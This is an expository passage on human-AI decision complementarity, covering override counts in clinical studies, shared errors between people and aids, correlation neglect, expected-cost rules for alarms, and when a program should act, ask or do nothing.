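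| | Person keeps their own answer | Person switches to the aid's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, aid wrong | Corrective override | Harmful switch |
| Person wrong, aid right | Harmful override | Helpful switch |

"Human correction" holds when corrective overrides outnumber harmful ones, and "algorithmic correction" holds when helpful switches outnumber harmful ones. If an answer always stands when the person and the aid agree on it, complementarity provably occurs if and only if both conditions hold.

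The proof counts the decisions that change. The pair makes more correct decisions than the aid alone exactly when corrective overrides outnumber harmful ones, and more than the person alone exactly when helpful switches outnumber harmful ones. To beat both, the pair must meet both conditions.

When the aid is more accurate than the person, human correction is necessary and sufficient by itself, because anyone who beats the aid also beats the person deciding alone. When the person is more accurate, algorithmic correction is sufficient by itself. Human correction is the same condition as the one given above for two options, expressed as a count of cases. The theorem makes no assumptions about how people think or how the aid works, so it is very general, but it can't be used to predict who will meet the condition. In practice, an evaluator can use it to decide what to count.

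Researchers often say that people rely on an aid appropriately if they accept most of its right advice and reject most of its wrong advice, but people who do this can still make more errors than the aid would alone. Suppose a doctor and an aid disagree in 120 cases, and the aid is right in 100 of them. The doctor accepts the aid's advice in 60 of those 100 cases and rejects it in 15 of the 20 where it is wrong. The doctor's reliance is appropriate by that definition, but compared with letting the aid decide, the doctor has corrected 15 errors and introduced 40.

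People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the aid agreed on, and the researchers extended the theorem to cover this. Corrective overrides must outnumber harmful ones, and helpful switches must outnumber harmful ones, each time by more than the net number of right decisions lost by changing agreed answers.

### Seven sets of clinical decisions

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to records of clinicians who diagnosed cases first alone and then with an aid. The final two columns give the number of overrides.

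| Task | Clinicians alone | Aid alone | Clinicians with aid | Corrective overrides | Harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
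| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

In the last three tasks, clinicians using the aid were more accurate than either the aid alone or clinicians alone. In the first four, they were more accurate than clinicians alone but less accurate than the aid. Algorithmic correction held in all seven tasks, so clinicians gained more than they lost by switching their answers. Whether they beat the aid depended on how often their overrides were right. Radiologists were right in 46% of their 440 overrides on knee scans, while endoscopists were right in 79% of their 1,205 overrides on colorectal lesions.

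The endoscopists were unusually good at telling right advice from wrong. When they disagreed with the aid, they rejected 64% of its wrong advice and 23% of its right advice. The radiologists mostly kept their own answers whether the aid was right or wrong, rejecting 91% of its wrong advice and 84% of its right advice.

The columns for the clinicians alone and the aid alone are the most useful for choosing between advising and automating. In every task where the aid was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians who used its advice were less accurate than the aid alone. In every task where clinicians with advice outperformed the aid, they were already at least slightly more accurate than it, so automating would have been a poor choice anyway. The colorectal endoscopy result is a good reason to give endoscopists advice, but it does not show that people can improve on an aid that is more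 accurate than they are.

The researchers call the pattern in the first four tasks a "dominance trap", meaning that a strong aid can prevent complementarity by making people less ready to correct it. The pattern is real, but judging from the researchers' counts, the cause seems to be that clinicians rejected the aid's advice too often when it was right. In those four tasks, they kept their own answer in between 68% and 87% of disagreements. They were still correcting the aid, and rejected at least 84% of the wrong advice that conflicted with a right answer of their own. A stronger aid makes rejecting advice too often more harmful even if people's behaviour does not change, since more of the advice they reject is right.

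For ulcerative colitis, the condition held even though clinicians rejected right advice about twice as often as they took it, with 345 harmful overrides against 174 helpful switches. They still came out ahead because corrective overrides outnumbered harmful ones and helpful switches outnumbered the 141 harmful switches. With the spinal X-rays, clinicians changed 26 answers on which they and the aid had agreed, 10 for the better and 16 for the worse. Complementarity still held because corrective overrides exceeded harmful ones by 36, far more than that net loss of six.

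Seven datasets are not enough to settle how often people meet the condition. Three of the endoscopy tasks come from a single study of 274 medical professionals, the X-ray data cover only 288 decisions, and the colorectal recordings are also among Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. The aid was simulated in the knee, heart and three smaller endoscopy tasks. The two tasks with a real aid produced the largest gains over the clinicians or the aid alone, whichever was more accurate. This may be because a real aid's mistakes have visible causes, such as a blurred image, that an experienced clinician can learn to recognise.

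### Helping people to discriminate

Lehner and colleagues thought designers could do a lot to help users tell right advice from wrong, and suggested three relatively simple ways. Designers could give users an accurate picture of how the aid works. Lehner and Zirk (1987) had found in an experiment that even a basic understanding of an expert system could improve performance dramatically. Designers could also build in rules that flag doubtful recommendations, for example when a lot of data is missing or small changes to the inputs would alter the recommendation. Or they could teach users about the biases that make people overconfident in their own judgement. Few aids of the time had such features, and Lehner and colleagues doubted that developers who wanted people to adopt their product would advertise its weaknesses.

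Flagging cases where an aid is more likely to be wrong can help users even if they get no better at judging its advice. Suppose an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a rule flags 200 cases containing 60 of its 100 errors. The aid is right in 70% of the flagged cases and 95% of the rest. Overriding it therefore increases the number of right decisions only if the user rejects wrong advice at more than 2.3 times the rate of right advice in flagged cases, or more than 19 times elsewhere. A user who rejects 80% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice has a ratio of four, which is enough only in flagged cases. They would make 800 right decisions if they overrode the aid wherever they had doubts, but 920 if they did so only in flagged cases.

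The benefit depends on the flags marking the right cases. Xu and colleagues found that their AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so flags based on its confidence would have been of little use.

Marvin Cohen, one of the 1989 authors, returned to the problem with Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman in a 1998 model of trust in decision aids. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people rely on machines, Lee and See credit them with the idea of resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is low if trust hardly changes when the aid goes from very reliable to unreliable. Lee and See contrast it with calibration, which is whether the amount of trust matches what the aid can do. They use specificity to mean trust that attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular time.

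The distinction explains why telling people how accurate an aid is may not be enough. The doctor who accepts 90% of recommendations from a 90% accurate aid seems perfectly calibrated, but has no resolution, and makes 820 right decisions instead of 900. Lee and See also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. High trust in the system may have been reasonable on most voyages, but the crew needed to notice that it had failed on this one.

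Using an aid does not necessarily teach people where it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI that produced errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, which is a change in overall trust. But errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although failing at something easy might seem a worse sign.

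Direct training has had mixed results. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) used examples to teach people when to rely on an AI that answered questions about passages of text. The researchers simulated the AI so that its errors would follow an easy-to-understand pattern, which they acknowledged as a limitation. They also warned that an employer could fabricate the examples to make workers rely on an unreliable AI.

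*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tested written rules about when to trust an AI. On road images, people alone and the AI alone were each right about 79% of the time, but people who used the AI without training were right only 77.2% of the time. Training made people rely on the AI 9% more. On multiple-choice exam questions, people with the AI scored around 75%, slightly above the AI alone, and training made no difference.

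*To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether people would rely on an AI system more appropriately after debugging it. The results did not support the researchers' hypotheses, and the researchers cautioned that people who see an AI's weaknesses may then rely on it too little.

The break-even condition shows how training could help people catch more errors and still make their decisions worse. Suppose the users of a 90% accurate aid reject 50% of its wrong advice and 4% of its right advice. They make 914 right decisions per 1,000, compared with the aid's 900. A course on the aid's mistakes then makes them more suspicious, so they reject 70% of wrong advice and 12% of right advice. They catch 20 more errors than before but also reject 72 more pieces of right advice, and their total falls to 862. An instructor who tested them only on the aid's mistakes would conclude that the course had worked.

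Campagner and colleagues nevertheless recommend training that shows people examples of an AI's errors or simulates disagreements with it, and they suggest making people record their own answer before they see the advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes regular exercises to test whether workers notice an AI's mistakes. A worker who missed a mistake would get a warning or take a course on staying vigilant. If workers kept missing dangerous mistakes, the employer might remove the AI. Such drills measure *f*, the acceptance rate for wrong advice. They should include plenty of right advice, because a worker who rejected everything would pass a drill made up only of mistakes.

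## When the user and the aid make the same mistakes

If a person and an aid usually make mistakes on the same cases, the person will seldom have a better answer when the aid is wrong. The best accuracy the pair can reach therefore depends on how much their errors overlap as well as on how accurate each is.

### The highest accuracy a pair can reach

Take the aid that is right in 70% of cases and the person who is right in 60%. Imagine a perfect referee who picks the right answer whenever either of them has it. The referee's score is a ceiling for any arrangement in which the final decision is either the aid's answer or the person's own. It equals the aid's accuracy plus the share of cases in which the person is right and the aid is wrong. Over 1,000 cases, it can vary a lot:

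| How the errors are related | Both right | Only the aid right | Only the person right | Neither right | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 300 | 400 | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Independent | 420 | 280 | 180 | 120 | 88% |
| Aid right whenever the person is | 600 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 70% |

Lehner and colleagues gave the 88% figure to explain the intuition that two heads are better than one. In the last row, the highest possible accuracy is the aid's own, so an advisory scheme can at best match letting the aid decide.

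Real pairs seem to fall between the last two rows. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in checking AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Panels of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, the ceiling would have been about 87%. It was 78%, because the panels were right and Sonnet wrong on only 12.7% of the questions. Even so, people were better partners for an AI than another AI was, with a correlation between errors of 0.41 for people and a model, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

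Giving people advice can lower the ceiling, because they may start to make the aid's mistakes. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, panels working alone were correct 36.7% of the time, while panels that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were correct 20.6% of the time. At the lower rate, the ceiling would be about 72%. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop. The panels' overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. An evaluator who checked only overall accuracy would have missed that the panels corrected fewer of Sonnet's mistakes.

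### The 1989 example with shared errors

Lehner and colleagues expected people and aids to share errors, since both usually draw on the same body of knowledge. To see how much this matters, they returned to the user who accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, and assumed that the aid is right whenever the user would be. After rejecting right advice, this user finds the right answer 0.6/0.7, or 86%, of the time. After rejecting wrong advice, they never do. Their accuracy is:

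0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.6/0.7) + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0 = 0.67

Lehner and colleagues compared this with an earlier result, which they quoted as 68%, and called the effect small. The earlier result was 66%, so accuracy seems to have risen slightly. But the new formula also drops the earlier example's assumption that considering the advice cuts the user's accuracy from 60% to 40%. It uses 0.6, the user's full unaided accuracy, instead. The gain from this change is larger than the harm from shared errors and so hides it.

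If considering advice doesn't lower the user's own accuracy, the user and the aid together are right 74.2% of the time when their errors are independent and 67% when they share errors. The first figure is above the aid's own 70% and the second is below it. If considering advice lowers the user's own accuracy across all problems to 40% in both cases, the pair's accuracy is 65.8% with independent errors and 61% with shared errors.

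In 1,000 cases, the user rejects 210 right recommendations and 210 wrong ones. With independent errors, the user corrects 126 of the aid's errors and introduces 84, a net gain of 42 correct decisions. With shared errors, the user introduces only 30 but corrects none, so overriding can only reduce accuracy. The difference between the two cases is 72 decisions, which accounts for the seven points.

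Shared errors do not affect the accuracy of a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong. That accuracy depends on how often the user accepts advice, how accurate the aid is, and how accurate the user is on average after rejecting advice, regardless of which cases the right answers come from. Shared errors reduce the benefit of being able to tell right advice from wrong, and in the extreme case they remove it.

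Lehner and colleagues concluded that it may be misguided to design aids to mimic human experts, then a popular idea. A program that follows a specialist's rules will tend to miss what the specialist misses, which is a good reason not to give it to that specialist as an adviser. It could still be used automatically, where only its accuracy matters, or given to a trainee, who makes different mistakes from the specialist's. Imitation may also have a benefit that the example leaves out. Lehner and colleagues recommend giving users an accurate picture of how an aid works, which users may form more easily if the aid reasons as they do.

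### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misjudge how much of an aid's evidence is new to them. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modelled this for numerical estimates in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. For example, a valuer might estimate the price of a house with the help of software.

The evidence comes in many small pieces, or cues, such as a recent sale next door. Each cue points to the true price with some random error, and the errors are independent. The valuer averages the cues they have, and the software averages its own. The precision of each average is one divided by the variance of its error, so an average of more cues is more precise. Write τₕ for the person's precision, τₐ for the aid's, and τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, such as the usual range of local prices. If each of them works alone and uses their evidence well,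 the average squared errors, or losses, are:

person alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τₕ)

aid alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τₐ)

Information overlap, λ, is the share of the aid's cues that the person already has. If the software uses 20 recent sales and the valuer already knows about 9 of them, λ is 0.45. The rest of the aid's evidence is new to the person, and the precision of this new information is:

*n* = (1 − λ)² / (1/τₐ − λ²/τₕ)

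A valuer who allowed correctly for the overlap would have a loss of 1 / (τ₀ + τₕ + *n*). The new information is worth more when the aid is more precise and less when the overlap is greater.

Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. A valuer who does this gives the software's estimate full weight, as though all 20 sales were news, and so counts 9 of them twice. Writing *T* for τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ, the loss becomes:

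person who counts twice = 1/*T* + 2λτₐ/*T*²

The first term would be the whole loss if the sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap.

The aid alone does better than this person once its precision exceeds a threshold:

τₐ > [τₕ − 2λτ₀ + √((τₕ − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτₕ(τ₀ + τₕ))] / 4λ

When the overlap is very high, the threshold falls below the person's own precision. The aid must then simply be more precise than the person, since otherwise the person would do best alone.

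If τ₀ and τₕ are both 1, the formulas give these results:

| Overlap | Advice makes the person worse than working alone | Person with aid beats both | Aid alone is best | Highest possible aid precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 | 2.22 |
| 0.67 | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 | 1.49 |
| 0.85 | Always | Never | Above 1 | 1.18 |

When the overlap exceeds one half, the user already has most of a weak aid's evidence, and counting that evidence twice hurts more than the new evidence helps. When the overlap exceeds 0.75, the user with the aid never does better than both the user alone and the aid alone, so the aid should decide automatically as soon as it is better than the user.

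These results come from how people combine the evidence. Suppose the overlap is 0.45 and the aid's precision is 1.8. The loss is 0.50 for the person alone, 0.375 for the person who counts the shared evidence twice, and 0.357 for the aid alone. A person who combined the two estimates optimally would have a loss of 0.350. In this model, such a person always does better than the aid alone, unless the aid already has all of that person's cues.

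The valuer could enter an estimate and let the software combine it with its own, weighting the two correctly if someone had measured the overlap. The software could also list its cues instead of reporting only their average. A valuer who then counted every cue once would have a loss of 0.334, which supports the 1989 argument for supplying information without a recommendation.

### Is automation inevitable?

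Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as AI improves, if people do not get better at using it. They assume that an aid improves by gathering more cues at random from a fixed pool. It therefore picks up familiar and unfamiliar cues in a constant proportion, so the overlap stays about the same while the aid's precision rises above the threshold.

When the overlap is fixed, the aid's precision has a limit because the shared cues cannot outnumber the person's own. This is why the table has a highest possible precision. The threshold is always below that limit, so an aid can still be precise enough that it should decide automatically. At the limit, the aid has all the person's evidence and more. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by the same six researchers, makes this point for yes-or-no decisions.

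A stronger objection is that the aid can reach only some of the evidence. Suppose there are 100 equally good cues, each with a precision of 0.02. The person has 50 of them, for a total precision of 1. The aid can reach only 60, and the person already has 27 of those, so the overlap is 0.45. The person's other 23 cues might be things that nobody has recorded, such as the smell of damp. The aid's precision is therefore at most 1.2, well below the threshold of 1.55. The person with the aid still does better than either alone, despite counting 27 cues twice. So automation is inevitable in this model only if the aid can reach enough evidence to cross the threshold. New sensors or better records might let it do so, though they would also change the overlap.

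The 0.75 cutoff depends on setting τ₀ equal to τₕ, and it approaches 1 if people know almost nothing beforehand. In Kong and colleagues' model of yes-or-no decisions, where both answers are equally likely at the start, the pair can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone at any overlap below 1. At an overlap of 0.85, a person who gives the AI full weight does better than either would alone when the AI has between 0.70 and 1.12 times the person's capability.

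### Do people really count evidence twice?

The best support comes from a study of professional radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). It found that radiologists treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own information, but also gave the predictions too little weight. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice.

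These two mistakes partly offset each other, because people who discount the aid's evidence also discount the part they have counted twice. Kong and colleagues measured both using records of people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with an AI. Participants gave the AI only about 29% of the ideal weight. The estimated overlap was 7% with GPT-4o and 13% with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The researchers could rule out that participants ignored the overlap completely, but could not tell how much of it they noticed.

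The model predicts that when people trust a weak AI this little, it would make their decisions worse only if the overlap exceeded about 86%. Still, GPT-4o alone was right more often than people who had its help, 88.4% against 85.1%. Because the overlap was so low, the likelier explanation is that people ignored too much good advice. Automation can therefore be the better choice when people have little trust in the aid, even if they share little evidence with it.

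*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) casts more doubt on the assumption. In the experiment, 377 people looked at photographs and estimated the chance that each person shown was over 21. They then saw whether an AI thought "over" or "under" more likely, and could revise their estimates. Someone who treated the AI as an independent source should have become more confident when it agreed. On average, people who already put the chance above about 62% barely changed their estimates when the AI said "over". They changed them most when it contradicted a confident view. Two other theories of how people revise beliefs predicted the answers better than one that assumed people treated the AI as an independent source.

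That pattern fit average behaviour better than individual behaviour, and fewer than half of the individuals passed the test for having such a cutoff. The recommendations also gave no probabilities, whereas Amin and colleagues' model uses numerical estimates. Correlation neglect plausibly explains how some experts misuse predictions, but the exact thresholds depend on behaviour that people do not always show.

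### When agreement is strong evidence

If two sources are independent, their agreement can be far more convincing than either opinion alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an aid each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who do not.

Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease. The aid flags 70 of them, along with 999 healthy people, so a person it flags has a 6.5% chance of being ill. The doctor is equally accurate. If their errors are independent, both flag 49 of the sick and about 10 of the healthy, so a person flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

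Suppose that doctors treat only patients who are more likely than not to be ill. Using only the aid's flags, or only their own, they would treat nobody. A perfect referee who could only choose between those two decisions would treat nobody either. If the doctors combined both sets of flags, they would treat about 59 people, 49 of them ill. So combining the evidence can give better results than even the best possible choice between the two final answers.

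The result depends heavily on the false alarms being independent. Suppose the doctor still flags 1% of healthy people overall, but 10% of the healthy people whom the aid flags, perhaps because the same shadow on a scan misleads both. About 100 healthy people would then have both flags, and the chance of illness for someone with both would fall from 83% to 33%. If the doctor copied the aid, the chance would be 6.5%, the same as with the aid's flag alone. A hospital cannot tell which case applies without records of how often the doctor and the aid are wrong about the same patients.

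### Why good probabilities are not enough

Combining a person's judgment with an aid's can produce less accurate decisions than either would make alone, even if both report honest, accurate probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for fixed rules that turn the probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. They assume that each source is calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which it gives a 40% probability, 40% turn out positive. To be at least as accurate as the worst source in every setting, a rule must essentially always follow the same source, except that it may follow another source that is completely certain.

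Applying their proof to the rule "average the two probabilities" gives a small example. Take these 100 patients:

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of illness | Aid's probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Healthy | 40% | 62.5% |
| 20 | Ill | 40% | 100% |
| 50 | Ill | 100% | 62.5% |

Suppose we then add another 100 patients with the doctor's and the aid's probabilities swapped. Both are calibrated. For example, the doctor gives 50 patients a 40% chance of being ill, and 20 of them are. Each alone judges 150 of the 200 patients correctly, or 75%. The two probabilities average 51.25% for the healthy patients, so the averaging rule wrongly calls all 60 of them ill and is right only 70% of the time. Following whichever source is more confident gives the same result.

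Someone with records of both sources could be right every time, because they would see that the patient is healthy whenever one source reports 40% and the other 62.5%, and ill otherwise. The theorem therefore does not rule out useful collaboration, but it shows that a guarantee requires knowing how the sources' errors are related, which neither source's own record reveals. Most users who see an aid's probability on a screen do not know this relationship.

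The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that averaging usually fails. It also covers only yes-or-no answers marked right or wrong. If the score is the squared error of a probability, averaging never does worse than the worse source. Automatic use meets the theorem's condition because it always follows the aid. Letting a person override the aid only when certain also meets the condition, provided that the person is never wrong when certain.

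### When nobody knows how good the aid is

Before seeing an aid's record, a cautious user may want to be sure that it will not make their forecasts worse. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when a perfectly rational person can be sure of this. If the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person only needs to know that the AI's forecasts have at least a minimum relationship with the truth. They can then give the AI's forecasts a small weight and be certain that their own will improve.

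If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the condition is stricter:

largest possible shared error < AI's minimum relationship with the truth × share of noise in the person's forecasts

The first two quantities are covariances, which measure how strongly two things vary together. Suppose the AI's minimum relationship with the truth is 0.5. If 40% of the variation in a novice's forecasts is noise, the shared error must be below 0.2. For an expert with 10% noise, it must be below 0.05. An expert can therefore be right to ignore an AI that would help a novice, even if the AI's forecasts contain some useful information.

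Byun and Wilder tested this with GPT-5 models. On questions about future events, the errors of people and AI had a correlation of 0.96. Some correlation is unavoidable, since everyone who thought an event unlikely will be wrong in the same direction if it happens. For predictions of social science experiment results, the correlation was only 0.22. They also tried prompts intended to make the AI's errors less like people's, such as asking it to take a contrarian view. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, and the safe way of combining the forecasts then reduced the squared error by about 6%. It brought no measurable improvement in the event forecasts without a special prompt.

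## Costs of errors and thresholds for acting, asking or doing nothing

The comparisons so far have counted all errors equally, but some errors can do far more harm than others. Stopping a healthy pump loses an hour's production, while failing to stop a faulty one may cause a fire. Accuracy is especially misleading when the event that calls for action is rare, because an aid that never acts can still be right nearly every time.

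### The expected-value criterion

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and an automatic system by the expected value of their decisions. The method needs the miss rate and false-alarm rate of each, the probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. The benefits can go into the costs, since a miss costs whatever a correct response would have saved. With *p* for the probability of a failure, the quantity to compare is:

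expected cost per case = *p* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a false alarm, which here means an unnecessary shutdown, costs $1,000. The person misses 20% of failures and shuts down 1% of healthy shifts. The automatic system misses 5% and shuts down 4%. Over 10,000 shifts with 100 failures, the results are:

| | Person | Automatic system |
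|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 20 | 5 |
| Unnecessary shutdowns | 99 | 396 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Total cost if a miss costs $10,000 | $299,000 | $446,000 |
| Total cost if a miss costs $100,000 | $2,099,000 | $896,000 |

The last two rows differ only in the cost of a miss, but that changes which option is better. The automatic system misses 15 fewer failures than the person and causes 297 more shutdowns. It is therefore the better choice once a miss costs more than $19,800, even though the person is more accurate throughout. If failures were one-tenth as common, the break-even point would rise to about $200,000, and the person would be the better choice even when a miss cost $100,000.

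The criterion takes the error rates as given, but a designer can often change how much evidence it takes to set off an alarm. In signal detection theory, *d*′ measures how well a person or system tells failures from normal running. If the evidence follows normal distributions, *d*′ is about 3.17 for the person in the table and 3.40 for the system. When a miss costs $10,000, making the system's alarm less sensitive would produce about 15 misses and 87 unnecessary shutdowns, costing about $240,000 compared with the person's $299,000. The person costs less in the table only because the system's alarm is set for more expensive misses. In this model, whichever has the higher *d*′ always costs less if its alarm setting fits the costs of errors.

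### Overriding an alarm

With equal costs and two options, a person improves on an aid if more than half of their overrides are right. Unequal costs move that threshold. Shutting down is worthwhile when the probability of a failure is greater than:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If an unnecessary shutdown costs $1,000 and a missed fault costs $100,000, the system should shut down when the probability of a fault is above about 1%. An operator should therefore cancel an automatic shutdown only when more than 99% sure that nothing is wrong.

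*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyzes a real alarm that signals to a control-room operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Sending someone to inspect an empty container wastes 750 shekels, while cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. When the alarm sounds and the operator also thinks the container is empty, the probability that it is empty is 99.997%. Inspecting then has an expected cost of about 750 shekels, compared with about 0.14 for cleaning. Cleaning remains the better choice even when the operator thinks the alarm is false, because inspecting would cost less only if the probability that the container was empty fell below 87%, and the operator's doubts are not reliable enough to bring it that low.

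An operator may also have to decide whether to act when no alarm has sounded. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best policy in two steps. The operator first updates the probability of a failure according to whether the alarm has sounded, then works out how much evidence of their own they need before acting.

In the pump example, 95 of the 491 alarms are genuine, so an alarm raises the probability of a failure from 1% to 19%. Without an alarm, the probability is about 0.05%. If a miss costs $100,000, the operator should cancel a shutdown only on evidence at least 24 times as likely when the pump is healthy as when it is failing. Without an alarm, they should stop the pump only on evidence at least 19 times as likely when it is failing as when it is healthy. If a miss costs $10,000, the threshold for cancelling a shutdown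 falls to 2.4 and the threshold for stopping the pump without an alarm rises to 190. These figures assume that the operator's errors are unrelated to the alarm's.

Together, the operator and the system could reach a *d*′ of at most about 4.6, the square root of the sum of their squared *d*′ values. If each miss costs $100,000, this would cut the total cost from $896,000 to about $200,000. To get all of that saving, however, the operator would need to see how strong the system's evidence was, and an alarm shows only whether the evidence passed a threshold.

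Designers usually choose the alarm setting that gives the best detection and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone. *Systems with Human Monitors*, which treats the alarm and the operator as two partly correlated detectors, shows that this setting is not the best for the two together. In the pump example, four out of five alarms are false. That is acceptable if the system shuts the pump down automatically, but an operator who must respond to every alarm may start ignoring them. The best setting for automatic use may therefore be a poor one for advisory use.

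### The price of a person's time

Advisory use also takes somebody's time. Suppose an operator checks all 491 alarms before the pump stops, and cancels 300 of the 396 unnecessary shutdowns and 2 of the 95 necessary ones. If a miss costs $100,000, the cancellations save $300,000 and cost $200,000, for a net gain of $100,000, or about $204 per alarm. If each check costs more than that, including any damage done while the pump keeps running, the plant should let the system act automatically, even though the operator is right in more than 99% of cancellations.

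*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes an AI agent that is stuck for lack of information and can either search for it or ask a person. The paper counts both the person's time and the wait as costs of asking. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than its chance of success multiplied by the cost of asking. Suppose an answer takes $6 of someone's time, and the expected wait is four hours at $2 an hour. A successful search would save $14, so a search with a 10% chance of success is worth up to $1.40.

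The best policy depends only on the number of failed searches. It sets one limit on failures before the agent asks and another on failures while it waits for the answer. Sending a question has its own cost, which the agent can avoid only before asking, so either limit can be the higher one.

A decision aid sometimes has no time to ask. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a model of engine failure during takeoff. In this model, the pilot should decide whether to abort while the aircraft is well below its decision speed, but the computer should decide close to that speed if the pilot might hesitate.

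### Actions that can be undone

Being able to undo an action makes mistakes less harmful, and so lowers the threshold for acting. Suppose a program can save its user $5 of work by doing something the user wants. If a mistake takes $1 of effort to reverse, the program should act whenever the user is more than 17% likely to want the action. If a mistake is permanent and costs $500, the threshold is 99%.

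Someone has to notice a mistake in time to undo it. If the user notices 90% of the reversible mistakes and the rest cost $500 each, the average mistake costs about $51, and the threshold rises to 91%. The middle phase of Utah's renewal trial has this problem because it relies on later review. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A doctor can stop an unnecessary precautionary treatment, but may be unable to reverse the damage from starting a necessary one too late.

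### When the machine is unsure what its user wants

A person may be worse than the machine at detecting pump failures, but usually knows better than the machine what they want. Asking is therefore more useful when the machine is uncertain about what the person wants. Horvitz analysed this kind of uncertainty in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Microsoft Research, 1999), using an email assistant called LookOut.

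LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Its designers had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

Without the option of asking, there are four outcomes: the program acts or does nothing, and the user either wants the action or does not. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between zero and one. Asking adds two more. Suppose the utilities are:

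| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.8 |

Asking a user who wants the action is slightly worse than acting at once, because the user has to answer. Asking a user who does not want it is a small nuisance, but much better than doing it anyway. If *P* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are:

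act = *P* × 1 + (1 − *P*) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8*P*

do nothing = *P* × 0.4 + (1 − *P*) × 1 = 1 − 0.6*P*

ask = *P* × 0.85 + (1 − *P*) × 0.8 = 0.8 + 0.05*P*

Without the option to ask, the program should act when *P* is above 0.8/1.4, or about 57%, where the lines for acting and doing nothing cross. If it can ask, it should do nothing when *P* is below 0.2/0.65, or about 31%, where the lines for doing nothing and asking cross. It should act when *P* is above 0.6/0.75, or 80%, where the lines for asking and acting cross, and ask when *P* is between these two thresholds. At 50%, for example, asking has an expected utility of 0.825, compared with 0.70 for doing nothing and 0.60 for acting.

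The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, while inaction is worse when a user who needs help is in a hurry, which lowers it. If unwanted actions were easier to undo, so that their utility was 0.6 instead of 0.2, the program should ask only at probabilities between 31% and 57%. If the user were so busy that both utilities for asking fell by 0.2, the program should never ask, and the single threshold of 57% would apply again.

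LookOut's actions were mild. It filled in a draft that the user could edit before saving, and when it could not identify a day, it displayed the most likely week or month. The same framework would apply to a program that sent invitations, but an unwanted action would have much lower utility.

The thresholds also depend on an accurate estimate of the probability. If the program estimates *P* at 90% but users want the action in only 60% of such cases, it will act and achieve an average utility of 0.68, when asking would have achieved 0.83.

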